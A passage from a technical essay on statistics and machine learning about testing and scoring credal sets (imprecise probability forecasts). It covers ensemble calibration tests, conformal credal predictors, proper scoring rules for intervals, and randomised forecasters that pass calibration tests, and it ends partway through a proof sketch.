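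The earlier test also chose a random combination of the classifiers for each set of artificial labels. It drew the weights evenly, but Jürgens and colleagues point out that this doesn't spread the combinations evenly over the credal set. With more than three classifiers, the combinations concentrate in the middle, where many different weightings give nearly the same forecast. The artificial errors therefore come mostly from the middle of the set. The newer test draws all artificial labels from the one combination being tested.

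This makes the result depend on the weight network. If a calibrated combination exists but the network doesn't find it, the tester may wrongly reject the set. Jürgens and colleagues give a proof that the rate of false rejections approaches the chosen level as the samples and the number of repetitions grow. Unlike the limits for betting and e-values, this guarantee doesn't hold for every sample size.

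The procedure also doesn't test exactly the stated hypothesis. In the earlier example, half the parcels are heavy and fall with chance 0.30, and half are light and never fall. The interval from 0.10 to 0.20 contains the calibrated forecast 0.15. But forecasting 0.20 for heavy parcels and 0.10 for light ones gets a better proper score, because it is closer to the truth, though it is not calibrated. With the squared-error score, the avoidable penalty is 0.02 for this forecast and 0.045 for the constant 0.15. The calibration term adds only about 0.001 to the 0.02, so a good weight network will produce the forecasts 0.20 and 0.10, and with enough data the test will reject.

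That verdict is right about validity but wrong about the hypothesis, since a calibrated combination does exist. The proof assumes that if any combination is calibrated, the one with the smallest penalty is too. This is true for valid sets but false for the parcels. The error helps a tester who cares about validity, because the test can reject invalid sets that satisfy the definition. It rejects this one only if the network can learn to tell heavy parcels from light ones. Otherwise, the network will settle near 0.15 for all of them, and the set will pass.

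### Simulated data

In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true distribution and can count the test's mistakes. Jürgens and colleagues began with two classifiers and two labels, using 400 items to learn the weights and another 400 for the test, and repeated each experiment 200 times. When the true distribution was in the set, the new test rejected at about the chosen rate, sometimes slightly more often, while the earlier test rejected far less often than the chosen rate. A third method tested only the simple average of the two classifiers and rejected far too often, because the average can be wrong even when the set is valid.

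When the truth lay outside the set, the new test almost always rejected the set, while the earlier test missed more cases. The reported success seems too good for the hardest setting, where the true probability was at most 0.02 outside the set. With 400 labels, an observed frequency near one half has a standard deviation of 0.025, so a test that rarely rejects valid sets seems unlikely to detect so small a gap almost every time.

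A second simulation had ten classifiers and five labels. To make the set invalid, the experimenters moved the true distribution 1, 10 or 20 per cent of the way from the edge of the set to a corner of the space of all distributions. The new test again kept close to the chosen rate of false rejections and detected more invalid sets than the earlier test, except with one calibration measure based on kernel functions, which gave unreliable results and had little power. Mortier and colleagues had also found that a measure of this type rejected valid sets too often. Testing the plain average detected the most invalid sets, but only because it rejected many valid ones too.

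### Real ensembles

Mortier and colleagues had applied their test to four collections of images, with two networks each, and to two biological datasets, which makes ten settings. They compared a single classifier with ensembles of ten, using two dropout rates (the share of the units switched off). These are the numbers of settings in which their test rejected:

| Classifiers | Most probable label | Each label separately |
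|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Dropout, rate 0.6 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Deep ensemble | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Deep ensembles look good in the first column, but a pass means only that some combination of the networks is calibrated, and that may not be the one people use. For one ensemble of ten networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the plain average had a calibration error of 0.168 for the most probable label. The best weights reduced this to 0.015 but lowered accuracy from 83 to 76 per cent. A user who takes the plain average therefore gets the more accurate forecasts but also the larger calibration error. The test also rejects too rarely, so a pass is weak evidence, and a rejection rules out only combinations with fixed weights.

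Jürgens and colleagues ran the new test on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. They used two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger VGG-19, and tested each ensemble on 5,000 images. The table gives the accuracy of the learned combination and the p-values for two calibration errors. The test rejects when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Images and network | Ensemble | Accuracy | p, relative entropy | p, squared distance |
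|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Deep ensemble | 87.3% | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| | Dropout 0.2 | 84.8% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| | Dropout 0.5 | 50.7% | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | Deep ensemble | 90.2% | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| | Dropout 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Dropout 0.5 | 89.6% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Deep ensemble | 58.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | Dropout 0.2 | 26.5% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
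| | Dropout 0.5 | 35.3% | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | Deep ensemble | 64.8% | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| | Dropout 0.2 | 62.0% | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| | Dropout 0.5 | 58.7% | 0.41 | 0.01 |

On CIFAR-10, both deep ensembles pass the test, but dropout passes only with the smaller network. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether an ensemble passes, since a dropout ensemble that is right half the time passes and one that is right 90% of the time fails.

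On CIFAR-100, the test rejects all six ensembles when error is measured by squared distance, but only one when it is measured by relative entropy. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that relative entropy leads to fewer rejections because the networks were trained with the matching score. But under relative entropy, all three ResNet-18 ensembles have p-values of 1.00, which means that the real labels gave a smaller error than all 100 sets of artificial labels. This is suspicious, because it should happen in only about one in a hundred tests of a calibrated forecast. Relative entropy may be insensitive to the way these forecasts are wrong, so those passes are weak evidence that the ensembles are calibrated.

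The learned weights also made almost no difference. Testing the plain average led to the same conclusion in all 24 cases, and its accuracy was always within 0.4 percentage points of the weighted combination's. The members of these ensembles may be too alike for any weighting to matter, or the weight network may have learned little. Either way, the new test's main advantage in the simulations, finding weights that vary with the input, did not show up on these photographs.

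A modeller can't tell from a rejection how to repair the set. Jürgens and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how much to widen a rejected set so that it includes a calibrated combination.

### When each item has many labels

Some datasets contain many people's labels for each item. If 60 of 100 people call a blurred animal a cat and 40 call it a dog, the tester can compare a forecast with the distribution (0.60, 0.40) instead of a single label. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) uses such data to set the width of a credal set through a form of conformal prediction, which turns a model's past errors into a margin for its next prediction.

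The tester trains an ordinary classifier and sets aside a calibration sample of items with known label distributions. For each of these items, she calculates a *non-conformity score*, which measures how far the classifier's forecast is from the known distribution. One choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. She then chooses an error rate α, sorts the n scores from smallest to largest, and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. The credal set for a new item contains every distribution whose score against the classifier's forecast is at most the threshold.

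Suppose the company has carried each of 99 types of parcel so many times that it knows the chance of a drop for each type. With two outcomes, the total variation distance is the difference between the forecast chance and the known one. For α = 0.10, the tester takes the 90th smallest of the 99 differences. If this difference is 0.05 and the classifier gives a new type a 0.15 chance of a drop, the credal set is the interval from 0.10 to 0.20.

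The method guarantees that the true distribution of the new item lies in its set with probability at least 1 − α. This follows from an argument about ranks. If the new type of parcel is just like the other 99, its difference is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it doesn't exceed the threshold. The guarantee holds however bad the classifier is. A worse classifier has larger errors in the calibration sample, which raises the threshold and makes the sets wider.

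The 90 per cent coverage is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new items. With a calibration sample of 99 items, a company's coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky sample could reduce it to 85 per cent.

### Coverage and set size

Javanmardi and colleagues tested the method on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which several people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They tried five scores. Four measure the gap between the forecast and the label distribution, using total variation, relative entropy, the Wasserstein distance (the least probability that must move between labels to turn one distribution into the other, weighted by how far it moves) or one minus the inner product. For the fifth, the model predicts a probability density over possible label distributions, and a distribution scores badly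 if its density is low compared with the peak.

Over ten random divisions of the data, average coverage met or exceeded the target for error rates of 5, 10 and 20 per cent. This confirms that the method works as the theorem predicts when the theorem's main assumption holds, which the random divisions ensured.

The sizes of the sets are more informative. Javanmardi and colleagues measure size as the share of all possible distributions that a set contains, so the vacuous forecast has size 1. These are the sizes for three pairs of sentences at an error rate of 20 per cent:

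| Score | Woman drinking water | People screaming | Snowboarder in midair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Relative entropy | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Inner product | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Predicted density | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Most of these sets contain between a fifth and two fifths of all distributions, although they may miss the truth one time in five. The density score adapts best to the item, giving a small set for two of the pairs and a large one for the third. The other scores apply the same threshold around every forecast, so they can't narrow the margin when a case is easy. The inner product's set can also be empty or leave out the classifier's own forecast.

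The training data don't need repeated labels. For CIFAR-10H, which adds people's judgements to the CIFAR-10 test images, Javanmardi and colleagues used a network trained on ordinary labels and kept the human label distributions for calibration and testing only. On one image, the network gave "cat" a high probability while people were almost evenly divided between cat and dog, and the credal set was suitably wide. With ten labels, however, the sets can't be drawn and have no simple formula.

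### What the repeated labels stand for

Each item has a limited number of labels, so their distribution is an estimate of the true one, and the basic guarantee applies only to that estimate. Javanmardi and colleagues expect the sets to cover the true distribution too, because noise in the calibration sample tends to widen them, but they don't guarantee it. To get a guarantee, they assume that the score based on the recorded labels is within some ε of the true score, except with probability δ. The tester then calibrates at the stricter error rate (α − δ)/(1 − δ) and adds ε to the threshold.

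Suppose the company has carried each type of parcel only 100 times. For a type with a 0.15 chance of a drop, the observed frequency is within about 0.07 of that chance 95 per cent of the time, so ε is 0.07 and δ is 0.05. For α = 0.10, the tester calibrates at 5.3 per cent. Even if the threshold stays at 0.05, adding ε raises it to 0.12 and widens the interval from 0.10–0.20 to 0.03–0.27.

The proof of this correction has a small gap. It applies the limit δ to items whose recorded distribution fell inside the set, but the assumption gives that limit only for items in general. Calibrating at α − δ, which is 5 per cent here, avoids the problem with very little downside.

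More labels per item reduce the noise, but they can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. If all the annotators take a fox for a dog, the label distribution gives "dog" a probability of 1. People's judgements are the right standard for predicting how people read a sentence, but to test a predicted chance that a parcel falls, the tester needs repeated runs.

### Average coverage and coverage for each input

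A coverage of 90 per cent is an average over the items that arrive, whereas validity would require coverage for every input. Suppose a fifth of the parcel types are heavy, and the sets contain the true chance for every light type but for only half of the heavy ones. Overall coverage is the promised 90 per cent, but it is only 50 per cent for a customer who ships only heavy parcels.

The tester can calibrate heavy and light parcels separately, which gives each group its own guarantee, but this again needs more data. At an error rate of 10 per cent, a group with fewer than nine calibration items has no usable threshold, so its set has to be vacuous. She can't do this for single inputs, because each would need its own calibration sample.

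Coverage for each input matters for decisions about single cases. If a valid credal set gives one parcel at most a 0.20 chance of falling, the company can promise that this parcel will arrive, on time or late, with probability at least 0.80. If the set is valid only on average, that parcel's chance of arriving may be lower than 0.80. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* builds sets of labels from credal sets with a similar aim. Every conformal method has average coverage, so the paper looks for further requirements. It bases them on an existing method that would give the smallest sets with coverage for each input if the true label distributions were known.

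The guarantee also requires the calibration items and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. If the company calibrates in summer but the floor is wet in winter, or if engineers calibrate on sturdy parcels because they survive repeated runs, the new parcel differs systematically from the calibration parcels and the argument about ranks fails. The argument also fails if an adversary picks the next parcel after seeing the threshold. The Sceptic's betting test does not require exchangeability.

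### A large model in place of the annotators

Repeated labels are expensive, and for many tasks nobody has collected them. *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference* (2025) replaces them with the predictions of a large model, so that small models can be calibrated for devices that can't run the large one. The method measures how far the small model's forecasts are from the large model's on a calibration sample, and uses a quantile of these distances as a threshold. For each new input, it outputs all the distributions within that threshold of the small model's forecast.

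The tester no longer needs annotators and can use any unlabelled input for calibration, but the guarantee now covers the large model's forecast instead of the true distribution. Suppose the robot's small model gives heavy parcels a 0.15 chance of falling, the large model gives them 0.18, and the threshold is 0.05. The set then runs from 0.10 to 0.20, which includes the large model's forecast but misses the true probability if heavy parcels fall 30 per cent of the time.

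The correction for noisy labels would apply here too, with ε as an upper limit on the large model's error. For annotators, one can estimate ε from the number of labels per item. There is no such formula for the large model's error, and measuring it directly would require the repeated labels that the method was meant to avoid. If both models learned from similar data, they may also share mistakes, and the threshold would be too small where they do.

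Ordinary single labels can still expose some of these failures. A tester can run the robot on heavy parcels and compare the share it drops with the upper limit of 0.20, or apply the test of Jürgens and colleagues, which works for any credal sets with finitely many corners. The small model's set meets this condition because, with two outcomes, it is an interval with two corners.

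## Scoring sets of probabilities

A test of validity gives a modeller no reason to keep a forecast narrow. If the robot drops each parcel with probability 0.15, the intervals from 0.10 to 0.20 and from 0 to 0.50 are both valid, but the narrower one is more useful to a company deciding how much money to set aside for breakages. The company also needs a measure that favours the narrower of two valid forecasts. Statisticians have scores for single probabilities that reward both accuracy and sharpness, and several groups have tried to extend them to sets.

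### How a proper score works

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a penalty, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.15 costs 0.85² = 0.7225 if the parcel falls and 0.15² = 0.0225 if it arrives. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports r, she expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

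The first term on the right doesn't depend on her report, and the second is zero only if r = p, so she does best by reporting what she believes. A score is *proper* if no other report does better on average than an honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards sharpness. In the earlier mixed load, half the parcels are heavy, with a 0.30 chance of falling, and half are light, with no chance of falling. A constant forecast of 0.15 has an average Brier score of 0.1275 per run. Forecasts of 0.30 for heavy parcels and 0 for light ones are equally calibrated but average 0.105.

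Bruno de Finetti, who helped found the betting theory of probability, came to prefer scores to bets for finding out what people believe. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, illustrate his reason with a bookmaker who thinks an event has an even chance but knows that his customer rates it at 0.75. The bookmaker can post a price of 0.70 and sell the bet expecting a profit, so his price doesn't reveal his opinion. A forecaster who faces only a Brier score has no opponent to exploit in this way.

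### Why intervals do not fit

Seidenfeld and colleagues start by scoring an interval at the end closer to the outcome, which is the upper end if the event happens and the lower end if it doesn't. The forecast "0.10 to 0.20" then gets a penalty of 0.80² = 0.64 after a drop and 0.10² = 0.01 after a safe run. But the vacuous forecast, "0 to 1", gets no penalty in either case, so everyone would report it.

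Adding a penalty for width can still reward a forecaster for misreporting the interval she believes. If the penalty equals the width, "0.10 to 0.20" has a loss of 0.74 after a drop and 0.11 after a safe run, while "exactly 0.20" has a loss of only 0.64 and 0.04. A forecaster who believes the interval therefore does better by claiming more precision than she has. If the penalty is a tenth of the width, "0.10 to 0.20" has a loss of 0.65 and 0.02, but "0.05 to 0.22" has a loss of about 0.625 and 0.0195, so she does better by widening her forecast.

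No choice of charge can solve this problem. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no continuous score for intervals that gives a single number can be strictly proper. One can see why by plotting each report as a point, with its penalty after a drop on the horizontal axis and its penalty after a safe run on the vertical axis. The precise reports form an unbroken falling curve, because raising the forecast lowers the first penalty and raises the second. An interval report adds one more point to the plot:

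- If the point lies on or above the curve, some precise report costs no more whatever happens, so the forecaster has no reason to report the interval.
- If it lies below the curve, the interval costs less than some precise report whatever happens, so a forecaster who holds that precise belief would report the interval instead.
- If it lies beyond an end of the curve, the same trouble arises for a forecaster who is certain of one outcome.

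The argument's only assumption about how the forecaster makes decisions is that she sees no reason to prefer one report to another that never scores worse.

Philosophers have found related obstacles, two of which Singh and colleagues summarise in their work on truthful elicitation. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler pointed out that the trade-offs can reward false precision, as the full penalty for width did. Schoenfield showed that any continuous score for sets either degenerates or fails to calibrate in natural decision problems.

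Singh and colleagues prove a version in which the degeneration is complete. Their forecaster prefers one report to another only if it scores at least as well on average under every distribution in her set. If she knows nothing, her set contains every distribution, including those that give a single outcome probability 1. A proper score must therefore rate the vacuous report, which is the set of all distributions, at least as high as any other report for every outcome. But a forecaster with a definite opinion must also expect her own report to score at least as well as the vacuous one. This is possible only if the two reports score the same in every outcome she thinks possible, so the score cannot depend on the report.

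A score can still reveal an incoherent forecast. Suppose a model gives each of "on time", "late" and "dropped" a probability of 0.10 to 0.35. Any two outcomes have a combined probability of at most 0.70, so the third must have at least 0.30, and the lower limits of 0.10 are too low. Seidenfeld and colleagues compare such a forecast only with others that are at least as precise, so the vacuous forecast can't win. A forecast of 0.25 to 0.50 for each outcome is equally precise, and its penalty is 0.375 whichever outcome occurs, compared with 0.4425 for the original forecast.

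### Two penalties in order

Seidenfeld and colleagues can restore honest reporting by keeping a separate penalty for each end of the interval. For a reported lower end x, the penalty is (1 − x)² after a drop and 1 + x² after a safe run. The expected penalty is 1 + x² − 2xp, which is largest at the smallest probability p of a drop that the forecaster considers possible. If she believes "0.10 to 0.20" and judges each report by its worst expected penalty, she minimizes 1 + x² − 0.20x by reporting x = 0.10. A mirror-image penalty leads her to report 0.20 as the upper end.

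Adding the two penalties brings the old problem back. For someone who knows nothing, the honest report "0 to 1" receives a total penalty of 2 whatever happens, while "exactly 0.5" receives 1.5. The forecaster must instead compare reports *lexicographically*, using the second penalty only to break ties in the first. Each end of the interval affects only its own penalty, so an honest report is best whichever penalty comes first.

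This method can elicit an interval, but it isn't much use for judging one afterwards. After 30 drops in 100 runs, the average lower-end penalty is 1 + x² − 0.60x, which is lowest at x = 0.30. The upper-end penalty is also lowest there, so the best report in hindsight would have been the observed frequency. The forecaster reports an interval only because she plans for the worst case in her own set. Ranking two models lexicographically would also let a tiny advantage at one end outweigh any disadvantage at the other.

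### Scoring the decision

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that evaluating a set requires specifying a *data model* and a decision problem. In their main data model, each outcome is drawn independently from its own probability, which can vary within a set. This is a version of the moving reading, without an adversary who reacts to earlier outcomes. The decision problem lists the available actions and the loss from each. A cautious decision maker takes the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the forecast set, and the forecast's score is the resulting loss. To summarise many outcomes, they take the worst-case expected score over the data model's set.

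Suppose the forecast for rain is 0.2 to 0.3, and the decision maker names a number *a* and loses the squared difference between *a* and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). If the chance of rain is p, her expected loss is *a*² + p(1 − 2*a*). For any *a* below one half, this is largest at p = 0.3. She minimizes this worst-case loss by naming 0.3, which gives 0.21, while the midpoint, 0.25, gives 0.2125. She would also name 0.3, with the same worst-case loss, if the forecast were "0 to 0.3" or "exactly 0.3", so a score based on her action is the same for all three forecasts.

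Fröhlich and Williamson explain such choices through *entropy*, which here means the expected loss of the best action when the probability p is known. For squared loss, entropy is p(1 − p), which increases up to p = 0.5, so 0.3 has the highest entropy in the set. They prove that a forecaster can replace a convex set with its highest-entropy member if only one action is best under that member.

The replacement can fail when there is no single best action. Suppose one action has a loss of 2 in dry weather and 7 in wet weather, a second has losses of 6 and 3, and a third has losses of 4 and 5. If the chance of rain could be anything, the third is the safest choice because its worst expected loss is 5, compared with 7 for the first and 6 for the second. But its expected loss is always halfway between those of the other two, so no single probability makes it the unique best choice.

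Their score is proper, since no constant forecast does better than the data model's own set. It isn't strictly proper, because for every decision problem there is some set that a single probability can replace without loss. However, for any two sets with different closed convex hulls, some decision problem distinguishes them. Suppose the forecast probability of rain is exactly 0.3, 0.2 to 0.3, or 0 to 0.3, and a decision maker is offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. At a price of 0.25, she buys it only if the forecast is exactly 0.3. At a price of 0.10, she buys it if the forecast is 0.2 to 0.3 but not if it is 0 to 0.3.

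### Calibration as a fair premium

A forecast can lead to good decisions and still misstate the losses to expect from them. Fröhlich and Williamson define calibration by imagining that the forecaster insures the decision maker against her losses. The premium is the worst expected loss according to the forecast, so it is again a kind of entropy. The forecast is calibrated if the largest expected value of the loss minus the premium, over the distributions in the data model's set, is exactly zero. If it is zero or less, they call the forecast *sub-calibrated*: the insurer may overcharge but never expects to lose money. A stricter version requires this separately within groups, such as the days on which the forecast recommends an umbrella.

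Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day brings a loss of 0.1, lacking one on a wet day brings a loss of 0.9, and the chance of rain varies between 0.05 and 0.15. The forecasts "0.05 to 0.15" and "exactly 0.15" both lead to carrying an umbrella, so they get the same score. But "exactly 0.15" gives a premium of 0.085, which is too low when the chance of rain is 0.05, because the expected loss is then 0.095. The interval gives a premium of 0.095, which covers the expected loss throughout the range.

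For a single true distribution, the same forecast is best for decisions and also calibrated. For a set, the two goals can conflict. Fröhlich and Williamson describe two countries:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cloudy day | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Chance of rain if cloudy | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Chance of rain if sunny | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A forecaster who doesn't know which country she is in could use the generalised Bayes rule, conditioning each distribution on the sky and reporting the resulting range, 0.85 to 0.95 on cloudy days and 0.05 to 0.15 on sunny ones. A cautious user would then carry an umbrella every day, with a worst average loss of 0.059. If the forecaster instead reports country A's probabilities, the user carries an umbrella only on cloudy days, and the worst average loss falls to 0.029, the lowest any plan can achieve.

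But a premium based on country A's probabilities is too low for country B, where the user loses 0.027 per day on average and the insurer collects only 0.009, a shortfall of 0.018. (Fröhlich and Williamson give the shortfall as 0.011, but the conclusion is the same.) With the generalised Bayes forecast, the premiums cover the losses in both countries, but the user makes worse decisions because the forecast treats each kind of day separately, as if the user could be in country A on sunny days and in country B on cloudy ones.

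### Experiments on robust training

These results bear on *distributionally robust optimisation*, which trains a model to do well on the worst of several groups instead of on average. Fröhlich and Williamson used American census data to predict whether a person has a job, with the 50 states as groups. Wrongly predicting a job cost c, and wrongly predicting no job cost 1 − c. They trained simple linear models in several ways and measured the average loss in the worst state on new data:

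| Training | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with a loss matched to c | 0.0463 | 0.1050 | 0.1294 | 0.0579 |
| Robust, with the logarithmic score | 0.0476 | 0.1104 | 0.1331 | 0.0632 |
| Ordinary, on all states together | 0.0487 | 0.1120 | 0.1337 | 0.0709 |
| One model per state, used as a set | 0.0504 | 0.1267 | 0.1440 | 0.0609 |

The logarithmic score is another strictly proper score, and engineers often train with it without asking what decisions the model will inform. This is harmless with a single distribution and unlimited data, because any strictly proper score leads to the true probabilities, which suit every decision. With a set of distributions, however, the hardest member depends on the loss, so training for the wrong loss can hurt performance. For example, a robust model trained for c = 0.1 had a worst-state loss of 0.0779 when tested at c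 = 0.9, about a third higher than that of the model trained for c = 0.9.

Matching the loss didn't always help. On a small heart-disease dataset with two age groups, the robust model trained for c = 0.1 had a worst-group loss of 0.0737 on new data, compared with 0.0507 for ordinary training. It also did worse than ordinary training on the training data, so the small sample can't be the whole explanation. The training used a smooth substitute for the real loss, and either the substitute or the optimisation may have worked badly. Fröhlich and Williamson present the experiments as illustrations, not as evidence of what usually happens.

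The forecasts differed more in calibration than in score. The set of state models was sub-calibrated in almost all cases, while the single-number forecasts sometimes badly underestimated the losses. On the job data, the set led to the worst decisions in three of the four columns, but it indicated more reliably how large the losses from those decisions could be.

### Two ways round the impossibility

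*Evaluating imprecise forecasts* (Konek, 2023) scores a forecaster by the bets she accepts rather than by her probabilities. She can err by accepting bets that turn out badly or by failing to accept bets that turn out well, and Konek's scores average the two kinds of error. A wider interval leads her to accept fewer bets, which reduces the first kind of error and increases the second.

A simple score of this kind, though not Konek's own, shows what the approach can achieve. Suppose drop tickets are on offer at every price from 0 to 1, to buy or to sell. A forecaster with the interval from p to q buys at prices up to p and sells at prices from q upwards. If losses on accepted bets have a weight of 0.6 and missed gains a weight of 0.4, her total penalty, up to a constant factor, is

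- after a drop: 0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4(1 − p)²
- after a safe run: 0.6p² + 0.4q²

With these weights, every other interval gets a larger penalty than "0.10 to 0.20" in at least one of the two cases, so the report is defensible. But a forecaster who believes the chance is exactly 0.15 would do best to report about 0.11 to 0.21, an interval whose width comes from the weights rather than her evidence. For any coherent set of acceptable bets, Konek aims to construct a score that makes the set defensible in this sense, though he claims only progress towards that aim. Success wouldn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because different sets can need different scores.

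Singh and colleagues attribute the impossibility to the forecaster's indecision. To resolve it, they have the decision maker announce how she will weight the distributions in the reported set and pay the forecaster a share of the resulting profit. Honest reporting is then optimal, but a forecaster who knows the weights can do equally well by reporting only the single distribution they produce. The decision maker therefore announces only a probability distribution over possible weightings and draws one after receiving the report. If every weighting has a chance of being drawn, the forecaster strictly prefers to report her true set.

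A yes-or-no event and a coin toss are enough to show the idea. Suppose a forecaster believes the event's probability is between 0.10 and 0.20. After she reports an interval, a coin toss selects which end of it to score with the Brier score. She calculates her expected penalty as if the probability were 0.10 when the toss selects the lower end and 0.20 when it selects the upper end. Overall, her expected penalty is 0.125 if she reports her interval honestly and 0.1275 if she reports exactly 0.15.

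The scheme relies on the strong assumption that the forecaster applies the decision maker's weighting to her own beliefs. If she privately treats the chance as 0.15 whichever way the coin lands, she expects a penalty of 0.13 for the interval and 0.1275 for "exactly 0.15". The actual penalties would also favour the single number if the robot dropped 15 per cent of its parcels. Like the lexicographic score, this scheme can give a forecaster a reason to be honest about her uncertainty, but the penalties don't show whether her interval was right.

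### A scorecard for storm forecasts

Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, works with *possibility* distributions, which rate each outcome from 0 to 1 by how compatible it is with the evidence. The ratings needn't add up to 1. If the highest rating is below 1, he treats the difference as a measure of the forecaster's ignorance. He doesn't try to combine everything into one score.

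His running example uses the risk categories of the US Storm Prediction Center. In one invented forecast, the ratings are 0.05 for no risk, 0 for marginal, 0.10 for slight, 0.20 for enhanced, 0.75 for moderate and 0.15 for high. Four of the five numbers on his scorecard use the ratings divided by the highest one, 0.75. His definitions give these values if the outcome is "moderate" or "enhanced":

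| Measure | Moderate | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of truth: rescaled rating of the actual outcome | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Diffuseness: average rescaled rating | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Support margin: depth of truth minus diffuseness | 0.72 | −0.01 |
| Ignorance: 1 minus the highest original rating | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conditional necessity: 1 minus the highest rescaled rating of any other outcome | 0.73 | 0.00 |

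A forecaster who rates every outcome as fully possible always gets a perfect depth of truth, but her diffuseness is 1 and her support margin is 0, so a reader can see that the forecast is uninformative. The ignorance measure is easier to abuse. Halving every rating changes only this measure, and no single outcome can show that the stated ignorance was too high or too low. A tester would have to collect many forecasts and check whether those with high stated ignorance do worse. Lawson demonstrates the scorecard on synthetic forecasts, so its value on real ones is still unproven.

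Also, the ratings correspond to a credal set only when the highest rating is 1, in which case they give lower and upper probabilities for every event. If the highest rating is 0.75, the possibility that some outcome occurs is also only 0.75, and no probability distribution fits that because its probabilities must sum to 1.

### A defect of sets or of scores

The impossibility theorem doesn't depend on what an interval means or where it came from. For a yes-or-no event, a score consists of two penalties, and precise forecasts already cover the possible tradeoffs between them. The theorem shows a limit on scores, but it gives no reason to think that the forecaster's evidence supports a single number. According to Singh and colleagues, Konek argued in 2015 that the lack of a perfect analogue of the scores for precise forecasts reflects an inherent feature of imprecision.

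Fröhlich and Williamson suspect that earlier attempts failed because they tried to score ignorance about a single true distribution. In their view, a proper score should lead the forecaster to the distribution that produces the data. If that distribution is precise, so is the best forecast, and the forecaster's ignorance isn't part of the target. This seems right for the fixed reading, where the width of an interval depends on how many runs the modeller has seen, which has no effect on whether the robot drops a parcel.

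The theorem creates a practical problem for anyone who wants to pay or rank modellers by a single number, since the payment will push some of them towards falsely precise or needlessly wide forecasts. A tester can avoid this by using two measures, first rejecting forecasts whose premiums don't cover the losses and then preferring the lowest premium among the rest. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that, among calibrated forecasts based on the same information, the data model's conditional set always has the lowest premium.

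Suppose the robot's chance of a drop varies between 0.10 and 0.20, and each drop costs the company 30. The forecast "0 to 0.15" sets a premium of 4.50 per run, which is too low when the chance is 0.20 and the expected loss is 6. The forecasts "0.10 to 0.20" and "0 to 0.50" set premiums of 6 and 15. Both cover the expected loss, so the tester prefers the first, which has the lower premium. She can find a premium that is too low without knowing the true range, by having a Sceptic buy the company's losses at the premium before each run and checking whether the Sceptic's capital grows.

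The forecast "0 to 0.20" would also set the premium at 6, because only the upper end matters to a company that pays for drops. The lower end matters to a repair shop that earns 5 per dropped parcel. The shop could count on an average of at least 0.50 per run under "0.10 to 0.20", but on nothing under "0 to 0.20". The tester therefore needs to score forecasts on both customers' decisions to judge both ends of the interval.

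## Forecasters that pass tests without knowledge

The frequency checks and betting games described so far rarely reject a valid model. But a forecaster who knows nothing about the robot can also pass many of them if he knows how the tester will judge him and chooses his forecasts accordingly. Passing such a test is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the robot.

### Calibration by tossing coins

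Suppose each forecast is a single probability that the robot will drop its parcel, and the tester groups runs by forecast and compares the forecast with the frequency of drops in each group. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, an adversary who controls the robot can work out each forecast beforehand. He makes the robot drop the parcel whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and deliver it otherwise, so every forecast differs from the frequency of drops in its group by at least 0.5. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, credit this counterexample to papers that Oakes and Dawid published in 1985.

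*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that forecasters who randomise can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about what they are forecasting. This holds even against an adversary who sees all earlier forecasts and outcomes, provided the adversary can't see the random draw that determines the next forecast. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), many journals rejected the 1998 paper without review because they thought the result "cannot be true".

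Hart's own proof, which dates from 1995, treats forecasting as a game:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the adversary's strategy, including the odds of any random choices in it. Before each run he would know the chance of a drop, and he could announce it rounded to the nearest of 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. Rounding adds at most 0.05 to his calibration error.
2. Luck also separates frequencies from chances, but over 1,000 runs it adds at most another 0.05 on average. His expected error is therefore at most 0.10.
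3. The number of runs and the list of forecasts are finite, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If a player has a good enough reply to every randomised strategy of his opponent, he also has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them.

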